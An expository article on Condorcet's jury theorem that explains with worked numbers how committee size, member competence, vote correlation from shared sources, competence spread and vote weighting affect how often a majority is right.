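# Why the internal structure of a very large committee, and not its size alone, determines how often its majority is right

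## What does Condorcet's theorem say about committee size?

Condorcet's jury theorem, a result in probability theory, relates the size of a group that decides by majority vote to the chance that the majority is right. It applies to a choice between two alternatives, one of which is correct, such as convicting or acquitting a defendant. If every member is more likely to be right than wrong, and the votes are independent, then a larger group is right more often than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

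The French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet (1743–1794) published the theorem in 1785, in an *Essai* on the probability of majority decisions. According to Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), he wanted to know under what conditions the decision of an assembly or tribunal is probably true. The meaning of "true" is clear in a criminal trial. For laws and elections, Barnett explains in *The French Connection*, Condorcet had in mind the law or candidate that would best serve the common good. He also concluded that wider participation makes correct decisions more likely. The theorem was then forgotten until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in the 1950s. Black doubted that elections have a correct answer, and the theorem does not apply where they have none.

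### Majority accuracy as a sum

A committee has n members, each of whom votes for one of two alternatives. A member's competence, p, is the probability that they vote for the correct alternative. In Condorcet's basic case, every member has the same p. Majority accuracy is the probability that more than half of the members vote for the correct alternative. An odd n is convenient because it prevents ties, but the restriction matters little. If a fair coin breaks ties, a committee of four is exactly as accurate as a committee of three.

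Votes are independent if knowing whether some members are right doesn't change the probability that the others are. The probabilities of independent votes can be multiplied, as Siscoe (2022) does in *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* for three jurors who are each right with probability p = 0.6. The probability that only juror 3 is wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, and it is the same for juror 1 and juror 2. The probability that all three are right is 0.216. The majority is right only in these four cases, whose probabilities add up to 0.648.

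For a committee of any odd size the reasoning is the same. A particular set of k members is right, and the other n − k wrong, with probability p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). There are C(n, k) such sets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of n. Majority accuracy is the sum over every possible majority:

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

This is the binomial formula, and it gives the following values.

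| Members | p = 0.6 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.510 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.515 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.519 | 0.317 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.540 | 0.154 |
| 101 | about 0.98 | about 0.58 | about 0.02 |

Adding members can make up for low individual competence, but slowly. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, note that when competence p is near 0.5, the majority accuracy of n members rises with p at a rate of about √(2n/π). With 101 members that rate is about 8, so each percentage point of competence above one half adds about eight percentage points of majority accuracy. A committee needs fewer than 140 members to be right 99 per cent of the time if p = 0.6, but roughly 13,500 if p = 0.51.

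### What two more members add

The first half of the theorem is that the majority becomes more likely to be right with every pair of new members. When two members join a committee of 2m + 1, they usually don't change the decision. If the original majority was ahead by three votes or more, two votes cannot overturn it, and if the newcomers disagree with each other, their votes cancel. The decision changes only if the original members split m + 1 to m and both newcomers join the smaller side. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) proves the result by comparing the probability that the newcomers correct a wrong majority with the probability that they overturn a right one.

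The newcomers may rescue the committee. Then m of the original members were right, m + 1 were wrong, and both newcomers are right, which has probability

C(2m+1, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(m+1) · p² = p · C(2m+1, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m+1).

Or they may spoil a correct decision. Then m + 1 of the original members were right, m were wrong, and both newcomers are wrong. Since C(2m+1, m+1) equals C(2m+1, m), this has probability

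(1 − p) · C(2m+1, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m+1).

The change in majority accuracy is the first probability minus the second:

P(2m+3, p) − P(2m+1, p) = (2p − 1) · C(2m+1, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m+1).

Everything after the factor 2p − 1 is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1. So accuracy rises with committee size when p is between one half and 1, which proves the claim.

The formula also gives the size of each gain. With p = 0.6, going from one member to three adds 0.2 × 1 × 0.24 = 0.048 to the majority's chance of being right, and going from three to five adds 0.2 × 3 × 0.0576, or about 0.035. Going from 99 to 101 adds about 0.001. Two extra votes can change the result only when the committee would otherwise split by a single vote, and such splits are rare in a large committee of competent members.

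### Why the limit is certainty

The second half of the theorem concerns limit accuracy, the value that majority accuracy approaches as the number of members grows without bound. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent trials is almost certainly close to its expected value. Each vote is correct with probability p, so the share of correct votes in a very large committee is almost certainly close to p. If p is above one half, a share close enough to p is a majority, so limit accuracy is 1.

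Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, bound the probability that the majority is wrong. The share of correct votes has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the majority can be wrong only if that share falls short of p by at least p − 1/2. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a deviation at least that large is no more than the variance divided by the square of the deviation, so the probability of a wrong majority is at most 4p(1 − p) / [n(2p − 1)²]. For p = 0.6 this is 24/n. The bound is crude, guaranteeing an accuracy of only 0.76 for 101 members when the true figure is about 0.98. But it goes to zero as n grows, which is enough for the proof.

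The limit can also be proved without the law of large numbers. A single member has accuracy p, and Shteingart and colleagues show that the gains from the growth formula, summed over m = 0, 1, 2, …, add exactly 1 − p, so the majority's accuracy approaches 1. Condorcet reached the limit through a series of this kind. Because mathematicians of his day already knew the law of large numbers, *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) treats the steady growth in accuracy as the novel part of the theorem.

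All these figures are probabilities calculated before the votes are counted. Once the votes are in, the probability that the majority is right depends on the margin, not the size of the committee. Grossi takes three voters with p = 2/3 and two alternatives that are equally likely at the outset. If the vote is two to one, the winning alternative is correct with probability 2/3, the same as if one person had voted, because two opposing votes cancel. Likewise, a 51–50 vote among 101 members is no more reliable than a single member's vote. Large committees do better on average because narrow votes are unusual in them. With p = 0.6, a typical result among 101 members is about 61 to 40, and a margin of 21 makes the odds that the majority is right (0.6/0.4)^21, or around 5,000 to one.

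If p is below one half, the factor 2p − 1 is negative, so each added pair of members makes the committee less accurate, and limit accuracy is 0. The table's column for p = 0.4 mirrors the one for p = 0.6, and a committee of 101 members with p = 0.4 is right about one time in fifty. MathWorld's *Condorcet's Jury Theorem* points out that the best jury in this case has one member. If p is exactly one half, size makes no difference to accuracy.

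Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that systematic incompetence is unstable, since a member who becomes aware of it can reverse every judgment. This argument is reasonable when members learn how their past decisions turned out, but a juror who never finds out whether the defendant committed the crime has no basis for making that correction.

### Independence, covariance and correlation

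Both proofs depend on independence as much as on competence. Without independence, the products in the binomial formula are wrong, and the variance of the share of correct votes need not shrink to zero as the committee grows.

To measure how far two votes depart from independence, let X₁ equal 1 if member 1 votes correctly and 0 otherwise, and define X₂ the same way for member 2. If both members have competence p, the covariance of X₁ and X₂ is the probability that both are right, minus p². Independent votes have covariance zero, because both are then right with probability p². The correlation is the covariance divided by p(1 − p), the variance of a single vote. A correlation of 1 means that the two members are always right or wrong together.

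Suppose p = 0.6, and member 2 tosses a coin before voting, copying member 1 on heads and deciding alone on tails. Member 2's competence is still 0.6, but the probability that both are right is now ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.36 = 0.48, compared with 0.36 if they voted independently. The covariance is 0.12 and the correlation is 0.12/0.24 = 0.5. Member 2 is right with probability 0.8 if member 1 is right, and with probability 0.3 if member 1 is wrong. If member 2 always copied member 1, the correlation would be 1. A committee of three in which two members always copy the third has an accuracy of 0.6, compared with 0.648 for three independent members.

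Correlation can also be negative, which helps the majority. Suppose exactly two of three members are right every time, and the one who errs is random. Each member has competence 2/3 and each pair has a correlation of −0.5, yet the majority is always right. Three independent members of the same competence would have a correct majority 74 per cent of the time. Arrhenius and Markström give the general version of this example, in which a bare majority is right every time. Real committees seem unlikely to err in such a regular pattern.

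For two votes, zero correlation is equivalent to independence. With three or more, every pair can be uncorrelated while the votes still depend on one another as a group, so independence is the stronger condition.

### Why a secret ballot is not enough

In the passage of the *Essai* that Barnett translates, Condorcet assumes that the voters have equal insight, vote in good faith and do not influence each other's votes. A secret ballot among people who have not talked to each other does not guarantee independence in the sense the proofs require, even though it seems to meet the last of these conditions.

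The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes causal from probabilistic independence. Votes are causally independent if no vote affects another, and secret voting achieves this. But if the same thing has swayed several voters, secrecy cannot make their votes probabilistically independent, meaning that no vote carries information about another.

Jurors who never meet can still have correlated votes if they all read the same witness report. Suppose the report is sound in three cases out of four, and each juror is then right with probability 0.7. In the fourth case it is misleading, and each is right with probability 0.3. Given the report, the jurors judge independently. Overall competence is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as before. But two jurors are both right with probability 0.75 × 0.49 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.39, so the covariance is 0.03 and the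 correlation is 0.125. If one juror is right, the report was probably sound, so the others were probably right too.

The report is an example of a shared source, which is anything that influences several votes at once. Evidence is the obvious kind, but common training or vocabulary can have the same effect. So can things irrelevant to the question, such as the temperature of the jury room, which Dietrich and Spiekermann mention. They also describe a correlation that arises without any shared evidence. If guilt is easier to recognise than innocence, jurors are more likely to be right when the defendant is guilty, and this alone makes their correct votes correlated.

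Majority accuracy still goes to 1 as the jury grows under this last correlation, as long as competence exceeds one half both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. The misleading report is more serious because it pushes every juror's competence below one half at the same time, so a larger jury is more likely to be wrong. The source of a correlation therefore matters as well as its size. *Independent Opinions?*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, distinguishes four notions of probabilistic independence, and which of them applies depends on the network of causes behind the opinions.

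Condorcet saw some of this. Barnett notes that a later part of the *Essai* considers voters who differ in insight, influence one another or act in bad faith, and that Condorcet thought this work necessary before anyone could apply the theory in practice.

### The largest committee the budget allows

Taken at face value, Condorcet's theorem implies that a committee should be as large as possible, because adding members always improves it. Arrhenius and Markström draw this conclusion and remark that it fits poorly with what people observe of committees. They cite Francis, who studied legislative committees, for the view that internal structure becomes crucial once a committee is large enough.

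The arithmetic above suggests that once a committee is large, its structure matters more than its size. With p = 0.6 and independent votes, a committee of 101 is right about 98% of the time, so adding a hundred members, or a million, can improve its accuracy by at most about two percentage points. If a real committee of that size is wrong much more often, its size cannot be the reason. Explaining its errors requires looking at which members rely on the same sources, who follows whom, how the members divide into subgroups and how competence is spread among them.

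The case for the largest affordable committee depends on the votes being independent and on every added member being as competent as those already serving. Competence, the probability that a member votes correctly, must also stay above one half and not fall as the committee grows.

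## How much does it matter who the members are?

The members of a real committee differ in competence, and some may do worse than chance. Suppose votes are still independent but each member i has competence pᵢ, and let p̄ be the average competence of all n members. Condorcet's proof assumes that every member has the same competence p, so it doesn't show whether the average is enough to predict how often the majority will be right.

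### What the average settles

For a committee's accuracy to approach 1 as it grows, it is enough that its members' average accuracy stays above one half by a fixed margin, however small. Arrhenius and Markström credit this result to Boland (1989). Owen, Grofman and Feld published a proof the same year in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*.

The Chebyshev argument for equal members also works when members differ in competence. The variance of the number of correct votes is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which cannot exceed n/4, so the probability of a wrong majority is at most 1/[4n(p̄ − ½)²]. This bound depends only on the committee's size n and its average competence p̄. If three members in five have competence 0.8 and the other two have 0.3, the average is 0.6, and a large enough committee is almost always right even though two fifths of its members are usually wrong.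 By the same reasoning, if the average stays below one half by a fixed margin, the majority's accuracy tends to 0 as the committee grows.

In a small committee, the majority can be wrong more often than not even when the members' average competence is above one half. Owen and colleagues give the example of three members with competences 1, 0.28 and 0.28. Their average is 0.52, but the majority is right only if at least one of the two weak members is, which has probability 1 − 0.72² = 0.4816. With three members, an average above about 0.529 guarantees that the majority is right more often than not. That threshold falls towards one half as the committee grows, and is about 0.502 for 101 members.

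An average competence of exactly one half is a special case because the spread of competence then matters at every committee size. Suppose a bare majority of the n members have competence n/(n + 1) each and the rest are always wrong. The average is one half, and the committee decides correctly only if all the competent members do, which has probability [n/(n + 1)]^((n+1)/2). As n grows, this approaches e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. In the opposite case, where a bare minority are always right and the majority almost never are, the probability approaches about 0.39. Owen and colleagues show that no other arrangement goes beyond these two limits.

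### Members who are nearly coins

Accuracy can approach 1 even if the margin p̄ − ½ shrinks as the committee grows, as long as the expected lead of correct votes outgrows their chance variation. The expected number of correct votes exceeds half the total by n(p̄ − ½), while the standard deviation is at most √n/2. In *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, Berend and Paroush (1998) proved that accuracy tends to 1 if and only if (p̄ − ½)√n grows without bound. They assume that some fixed share of the members are neither almost infallible nor almost always wrong, which they think holds in any practical case.

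If members vote independently, a growing committee's majority can become almost certain to be right even as average competence falls towards one half, provided the margin above one half shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the number of members. If the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, adding members doesn't make the majority more reliable. A committee of 100 with average competence 0.6, one of 10,000 with 0.51 and one of a million with 0.501 are all right about 98 per cent of the time.

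Berend and Paroush give the example pᵢ = ½ + 1/i^h, for all but the earliest members, with h below one half. With h = ¼, the 10,000th member has competence 0.6 and the hundred-millionth has 0.51, and limit accuracy is still 1. A sequence that falls faster behaves quite differently. Let pᵢ = ½ + 1/[2(i + 1)], so that the first members have competences 0.75, 0.667, 0.625 and 0.6. Every member is better than a coin, and yet majority accuracy goes to one half:

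| Members | Average competence | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.681 | 0.760 |
| 101 | 0.521 | about 0.66 |
| 10,001 | 0.5004 | about 0.535 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.50001 | about 0.505 |

Each late member adds almost nothing to the expected lead but, like a coin toss, adds nearly ¼ to the variance. Paroush (1998) warned of this danger in *Stay away from fair coins*. Even if every pᵢ exceeds one half, the majority's accuracy may not approach 1 as the committee grows. It does approach 1 if every pᵢ is at least ½ + ε for one fixed ε above zero, since such a committee is at least as accurate as one whose members all have competence ½ + ε, and Condorcet's theorem covers the latter.

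Paroush suggests that the warning may explain why democracies keep some groups, such as the very young, from voting. The mathematics gives this little support. The table depends on each newcomer's chance of being right falling ever closer to one half, with nobody better joining later. If a fixed share of members toss coins, the majority still becomes almost certain to be right as the committee grows, because the members' average chance of being right stays above one half by a fixed margin. Even if only 200 of 10,000 members always know the answer and the rest toss coins, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

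Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, examines how likely a large group is to satisfy Berend and Paroush's condition if nobody knows anything about its members. The paper treats their competences as random draws from a distribution with mean one half, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The average of n draws typically differs from one half by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and is about as likely to fall below one half as above it. Even when the average is above one half, this margin is slightly too small to meet the condition, so with probability 1 the committee does not approach certainty. A reader who thinks people are generally better than chance will reject the assumption of a mean of one half, and the conclusion reverses if the distribution leans far enough towards competence. But the theorem doesn't show that it does, so that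 would take evidence about the voters.

### Same average, different spread

Two committees can have the same size and the same average competence and still differ in accuracy. *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Hoeffding, 1956) shows that, if the average is high enough, a committee does worst when all its members are equally competent. Suppose n members with average competence p̄ vote independently, and let S be the number of correct votes. For any whole numbers b and c with b ≤ np̄ ≤ c, the probability that S lies between b and c, inclusive, is lowest when all the competences are equal, unless the range covers every possible outcome.

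For a majority vote, b is (n + 1)/2 and c is n. The theorem therefore applies when np̄ is at least (n + 1)/2, which means that average competence is at least ½ + 1/(2n). Under that condition a committee of equals is the least accurate of all committees with its size and average. The reason lies in the variance, which Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, write as

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (pᵢ − p̄)².

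Any spread in competence makes the second sum positive, which makes the number of correct votes more predictable. This is an advantage if the expected number is already a majority.

Unequal competence can be a disadvantage when the average is below the threshold, which is two thirds for three members. A committee with competences 1, 0.28 and 0.28 averages only 0.52, and its majority is right with probability 0.48, while three equal members at 0.52 would reach 0.53. This example refutes Arrhenius and Markström's claim that, for every fixed average above one half, an unequal committee does at least as well as an equal one. Leaving out the threshold hardly matters for a large committee, since with 101 members it is about 0.505.

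Gleser (1975), in a paper also called *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, extended the comparison to two unequal committees. Suppose committees A and B have the same size and the same total competence, and that for every k, the k best members of A have at least as much total competence as the k best of B. Then A is said to majorize B, which means roughly that A's competence is more concentrated. Gleser showed that A is at least as likely to have a correct majority, provided the total competence, np̄, is at least (n + 3)/2. For 101 members, that requires an average competence of about 0.515. For three members, it requires an average of 1, so the result is not useful there.

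Feld and Grofman (1984) show in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* that if every member has competence of at least one half, moving competence from a weaker member to a stronger one never lowers majority accuracy, whatever the average. The transfer makes it less likely that the two members are both right, and less likely by the same amount that they are both wrong. If they are both right, they correct a wrong majority of one vote among the other members, and if they are both wrong, they overturn a correct majority of one. Since every member is at least as likely to be right as wrong, the others are at least as likely to have a correct majority of one as a wrong one, so the transfer prevents at least as many errors as it causes.

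Some committees of three show the size of these effects and also how easily they mislead.

| Competences | Average | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.784 |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.788 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.792 |
| 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.532 |
| 1, 1, 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

Arrhenius and Markström compare the first row with the fourth and argue that the first four rows don't prove that variety helps. Because the average is held fixed, whenever one member gets worse, others must get better, and the better members raise the accuracy. In the fourth row, the two perfect members outvote the third whatever the third does, and accuracy is the same in the last row, where the third member's competence is 0.7 instead of 0.1. In the fifth row, one member is weak and nobody has improved to make up for it, and accuracy drops from 0.784 to 0.532.

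People usually call a committee diverse because its members draw on different information and reasoning, not because they differ in competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that such members can still be right equally often. These differences affect how much the members' votes depend on one another, but all these theorems assume that the votes are independent.

The spread of competence matters less as a committee grows, but its effect fades gradually. In a committee of about a hundred members with an average competence of 0.6, the majority is right with probability about 0.98 if all members are equally competent, and about 0.995 if half have competence 0.9 and half 0.3.

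### More members or better ones

Whoever sets up a committee can seldom keep average competence fixed as it grows, because the best candidates usually join first and each enlargement brings in weaker ones. Berend and Sapir, in *Monotonicity in Condorcet Jury Theorem*, give a simple case in which enlargement makes the majority less accurate. The majority of three members, each with competence 0.9, is right with probability 0.972, and adding two members with competence 0.6 reduces this to 0.943.

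The argument about two newcomers from Condorcet's proof gives the exact dividing line. If the existing members all have competence p and the newcomers both have competence q, the newcomers raise accuracy when

[q/(1 − q)]² > p/(1 − p).

The left-hand side is the square of a newcomer's odds of being right, and the right-hand side is an existing member's odds. When the newcomers overturn a one-vote lead, majority rule in effect gives two newcomers' votes priority over one existing member's, which helps only if the two votes together are better evidence than the one. The condition does not depend on the committee's size. Newcomers need a competence above about 0.55 if the existing members are at 0.6, and above 0.75 if they are at 0.9. So adding weaker members often helps, but the minimum competence they need rises with that of the existing members. Sapir's *Generalized means of jurors' competencies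 and marginal changes of jury's size* derives a necessary and sufficient condition for committees whose existing members differ in competence.

A committee that fails the test once may still become more accurate as it grows further. If members with competence 0.6 keep joining the three at 0.9, accuracy falls to about 0.91 with ten newcomers. It then rises toward 1, because average competence stays above one half by a fixed margin. But it takes more than sixty newcomers to get back to the 0.972 that the first three members had alone.

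In *Optimum committee size*, Karotkin and Paroush study this choice between quality and quantity when competence declines as the team grows, and give criteria and an algorithm for finding the best size. One comparison is between a committee of equally competent members and a committee with two more members, where everyone is slightly less competent. A majority of three members with competence 0.8 is right with probability 0.896, and a majority of five members with competence 0.75 is right practically as often, so lowering each member's competence by five percentage points cancels the gain from two extra votes.

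For larger committees, *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives an approximate relation between competence and size. The number of members needed for a given accuracy is proportional to p(1 − p)/(p − ½)², where p is the members' competence. When p is near one half, a small improvement in competence therefore greatly reduces the number of members needed. A committee at 0.55 needs about four times as many members as one at 0.6, and a committee at 0.51 needs about a hundred times as many.

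Even a newcomer who is better than the average member can make the majority less accurate. In an example from Feld and Grofman, a group has three members with competences 1, 1 and 0.5, so its majority is always right. If a fourth member with competence 0.9 joins and a coin breaks ties, accuracy falls to 0.975, because the newcomer and the weakest member can now both be wrong, which produces a tie. Feld and Grofman prove that a newcomer is certain to help if every existing member has a competence of at least 0.5 and the newcomer's competence exceeds the accuracy of the existing majority. In a large committee, few useful newcomers would meet the second condition.

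All of this assumes that the organiser knows who the better members are. Berend and Sapir consider an organiser who doesn't know and draws the committee at random from a fixed pool. If nobody in the pool is worse than a coin toss, a larger odd-sized committee is never less accurate than a smaller one, and it is strictly more accurate unless everyone in the pool is right exactly half the time. From a pool with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, one random member is right with probability 0.78, three random members with 0.886 and all five with 0.943. Size helps again here because a larger random committee is, on average, no weaker than a smaller one. Ben-Yashar and Paroush (2000), in *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem*, had earlier compared a majority with a single member chosen at random.

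An organiser who can identify the three best of these five people should therefore appoint only those three, for an accuracy of 0.972, but one who cannot tell the five apart should appoint them all.

### Weighting the votes

An organiser who knows the competences can do better than exclude the weaker members, by giving votes unequal weight. Suppose alternatives A and B are equally likely at the outset, and each member's competence is the same whichever of them is correct. If A is correct, every member who voted for A was right and every member who voted for B was wrong. Because the votes are independent, the probability of the whole pattern is the product of pᵢ over A's supporters and 1 − pᵢ over B's. If B is correct, the two factors change places. Dividing one product by the other gives the odds in favour of A:

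∏ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over A's supporters, divided by ∏ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over B's supporters.

A is the more probable answer when this ratio exceeds 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the committee should choose A when its supporters have the greater total weight, with weights

wᵢ = ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)].

No other rule can be more accurate, because this one picks the more probable alternative for every pattern of votes. Paroush credits the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and to Shapley and Grofman (1984).

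A member with competence 0.6 has weight 0.41, one with 0.7 has 0.85, and one with 0.9 has 2.20. A member who votes by tossing a coin has weight zero. Members who are usually wrong have negative weights, so the committee should count their votes for the other side.

Romaniega Sancho compares three rules for a committee with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Following one of the two experts gives an accuracy of 0.9, an equal vote gives 0.877, and a suitably weighted vote gives 0.927. Under those weights, the two experts decide whenever they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when the experts disagree.

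The weights also explain the earlier results on enlargement. When existing members are equally accurate and all votes count equally, adding two members improves accuracy exactly when their combined weight exceeds that of one existing member. Two members at 0.6 have a combined weight of 0.81, compared with 2.20 for one member at 0.9, so giving them equal votes lowers accuracy. In a weighted vote, they could never overturn the majority of the three strong members, and accuracy would stay at 0.972. With optimal weights, adding a member can't reduce accuracy, because the committee can always ignore that member.

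A similar comparison shows when a committee of three should follow its best member instead of voting. If the members' competences are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the two weaker members together outweigh the strongest, and the majority's accuracy is 0.826, higher than the strongest member's 0.8. If one of the weaker members has a competence of 0.6 instead, the strongest outweighs the other two, and the majority's accuracy falls to 0.788.

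Paroush uses the weights to build a committee of unlimited size in which the first member always outweighs all the others combined. The first member has competence 0.9 and the second has 0.75, which carries half the weight. Each later member has half the weight of the one before, giving competences of about 0.63, 0.57 and 0.53 for the next three. The best possible rule is then to follow the first member, so an equal vote can never be right more than 90 per cent of the time, however many members join.

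Weighted voting has practical limits. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, note that weighted voting is not anonymous, because the outcome depends on who cast which vote. Feld and Grofman set it aside because the competence of particular people is often unknown. Grofman and colleagues suggest estimating competence from how often each member agrees with the majority. That works if the majority is usually right and the votes are independent, but if members make the same mistakes, it would reward conformity. Because negative weights would be hard to defend in any election, Romaniega Sancho studies rules that give every voter a weight of at least one and more to voters who seem more competent.

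### Members who lean towards one answer

A single number for competence can hide a bias towards one of the alternatives. Suppose jurors who convict readily are each right with probability 0.9 when the defendant is guilty but only 0.4 when the defendant is innocent. If guilt and innocence are equally likely, each juror's competence is 0.65. A jury of 101 of these jurors convicts nearly all the guilty and about 98 per cent of the innocent, so its accuracy is only about 0.51. If half of them had the opposite bias, each juror's competence would still be 0.65, but average competence would be about 0.65 whether the defendant was guilty or innocent, and the jury would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

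In *Optimal Committee Performance*, Stone and Kagotani (2013) used simulations to compare how much size and differences between members affect a committee's performance. When bias was low, the committee's composition mattered little. When bias was high, composition could matter a great deal, yet the best committees of strongly biased members performed similarly to the best committees of mildly biased ones. The two juries suggest that this is because opposite biases cancel in a well-mixed committee. In the one-sided jury, adding members with the same bias only makes it more certain that an innocent defendant will be convicted.

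## What limits a large committee whose members share a source?

Opposite biases cancel in a large committee because the members err separately. A shared source, such as the misleading witness report, makes members err together, so new members repeat the error instead of outvoting it. As the committee grows, the probability that its majority is right then usually approaches a limit below 1, which a short calculation gives exactly.

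### The limit formula

The circumstances c of a decision are everything that can affect more than one vote. When the circumstances are fixed, votes vary only for private reasons, perhaps because one juror slept badly or another wasn't listening when the witness spoke. If these private reasons are unrelated, the votes are independent given the circumstances, and each member is right with a probability p(c) that depends on c.

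Condorcet's binomial formula applies within each set of circumstances. Overall majority accuracy is the average of the results, weighted by how often each set occurs:

majority accuracy = Σ Pr(c) · P(n, p(c)).

As n grows, P(n, p(c)) goes to 1 if p(c) is above one half and to 0 if it is below. If p(c) is exactly one half, it stays there. The average therefore approaches

limit accuracy = Pr[p(c) > ½] + ½ · Pr[p(c) = ½].

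*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) shows that as a committee grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches a limit that does not depend on the number of members. This limit is the probability that the circumstances make members more often right than wrong, plus half the probability that the circumstances make them equally likely to be right or wrong.

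Suppose the circumstances are good in 80 per cent of decisions and misleading in the other 20 per cent. Each member is right with probability 0.6 in good circumstances and 0.4 in misleading ones, so a member's overall competence is 0.56. The last column shows a committee of equally competent members who vote independently.

| Members | Good circumstances | Misleading circumstances | Overall | Independent votes |
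|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.560 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.154 | 0.708 | about 0.73 |
| 101 | about 0.98 | about 0.02 | about 0.79 | about 0.89 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

A dependence too weak to matter in a small committee can determine how well a large one does. With three members, the shared circumstances lower the majority's chance of being right by about a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice in practice. With 101 members, they lower it by ten points, and the chance never exceeds 0.8 for a committee of any size.

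As the committee grows, its majority's accuracy approaches a limit that depends on whether p(c), a member's chance of being right in circumstances c, is above or below one half. The distance from one half affects only how quickly accuracy approaches that limit. Suppose circumstances are good 80% of the time and misleading otherwise, and each member is right with probability 0.6 in good circumstances and 0.4 in misleading ones. If training raises the 0.6 to 0.9, a single member's accuracy rises from 0.56 to 0.80, but the limit stays at 0.8. If training instead raises the 0.4 to 0.51, a single member gains only about two percentage points, but the limit rises to 1.

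Average competence can be a poor guide to how often the majority of a very large committee is right. If each member is right with probability 0.51 in 98 per cent of decisions and always wrong in the rest, average competence is just under one half, but the majority's accuracy approaches 0.98 as the committee grows.

### Independence and competence pull apart

Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the problem with a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and keeps them from talking to each other. If the banks' balance sheets look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will still be wrong. They may also rely on the same theory, such as one about how the prices of certain credit derivatives move together.

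Dietrich (2008) points out in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that two claims a defender of Condorcet could reasonably make refer to different probabilities. One is that the economists judge independently once they have the evidence in front of them, and the other is that they are right more often than not.

The claim of independence is about one particular decision, with its evidence and every other common cause held constant. It rests on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that events which don't affect each other are independent given their common causes. But whether the economists are competent on this question depends on whether its evidence is misleading, and an observer can hardly know that without knowing the answer. Someone who sees that the evidence strongly suggests growth can predict that most of the panel will forecast growth.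 Their competence on the question is then close to 1 if the economy grows and close to 0 if the recession comes.

The claim that members are competent applies to decisions drawn at random from a wide class, such as all yes-or-no questions about next year's economy. Misleading evidence is presumably the exception in such a class, so it is fair to assume that each member is right more than half the time. But the members' shared evidence varies from one decision to the next, which makes their votes correlated. Suppose an observer knows that alternative 1 is correct and learns that 99 members of a panel of 100 chose alternative 0. The observer should infer that something misled them and expect the remaining member to be wrong too. If the votes were independent, the 99 votes would not help the observer predict the last one.

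Independence is plausible only if the description of the decision includes nearly everything the members have in common, while competence is plausible only if the description includes very little of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the two assumptions don't contradict each other. Both would hold for a class of decisions in which no circumstances ever made members more often wrong than right, but few real classes of decisions are like that.

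Dietrich also doubts that much randomness is left once the circumstances are held constant. If all the evidence is public and members respond to nothing else, perfectly rational members have no private reason to vote differently, and p(c) is always 1 or 0. A single member is then as accurate as a committee of a million, because everyone casts the same vote. Members who are right with probability 0.6 or 0.4 in given circumstances vote much more randomly, and a larger committee averages out that randomness.

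### When a larger committee is still a better one

Dietrich and Spiekermann respond by keeping independence given the circumstances and weakening the assumption about competence. They allow p(c), the probability that a member is right in circumstances c, to fall below one half in some circumstances, but require that it "tends to exceed" one half. This means that for every positive ε, p(c) equals ½ + ε at least as often as it equals ½ − ε. For example, members are right with probability 0.6 at least as often as with probability 0.4.

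The Stanford entry lists their result as the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem. Under these assumptions, majority accuracy never falls as the committee grows through odd sizes, and it approaches the value in the limit formula. That value is below 1 unless p(c) is certain to exceed one half.

Pairing each high competence with its mirror image explains the first part. Suppose p(c) is ½ + ε with probability a and ½ − ε with probability b, and write P for P(n, ½ + ε). Majorities are wrong at ½ − ε exactly as often as they are right at ½ + ε, so together the two cases contribute

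a · P + b · (1 − P) = b + (a − b) · P.

P increases as the committee grows, so this sum can't fall if a is at least b. Adding up all such pairs gives the result whenever p(c) takes separate values.

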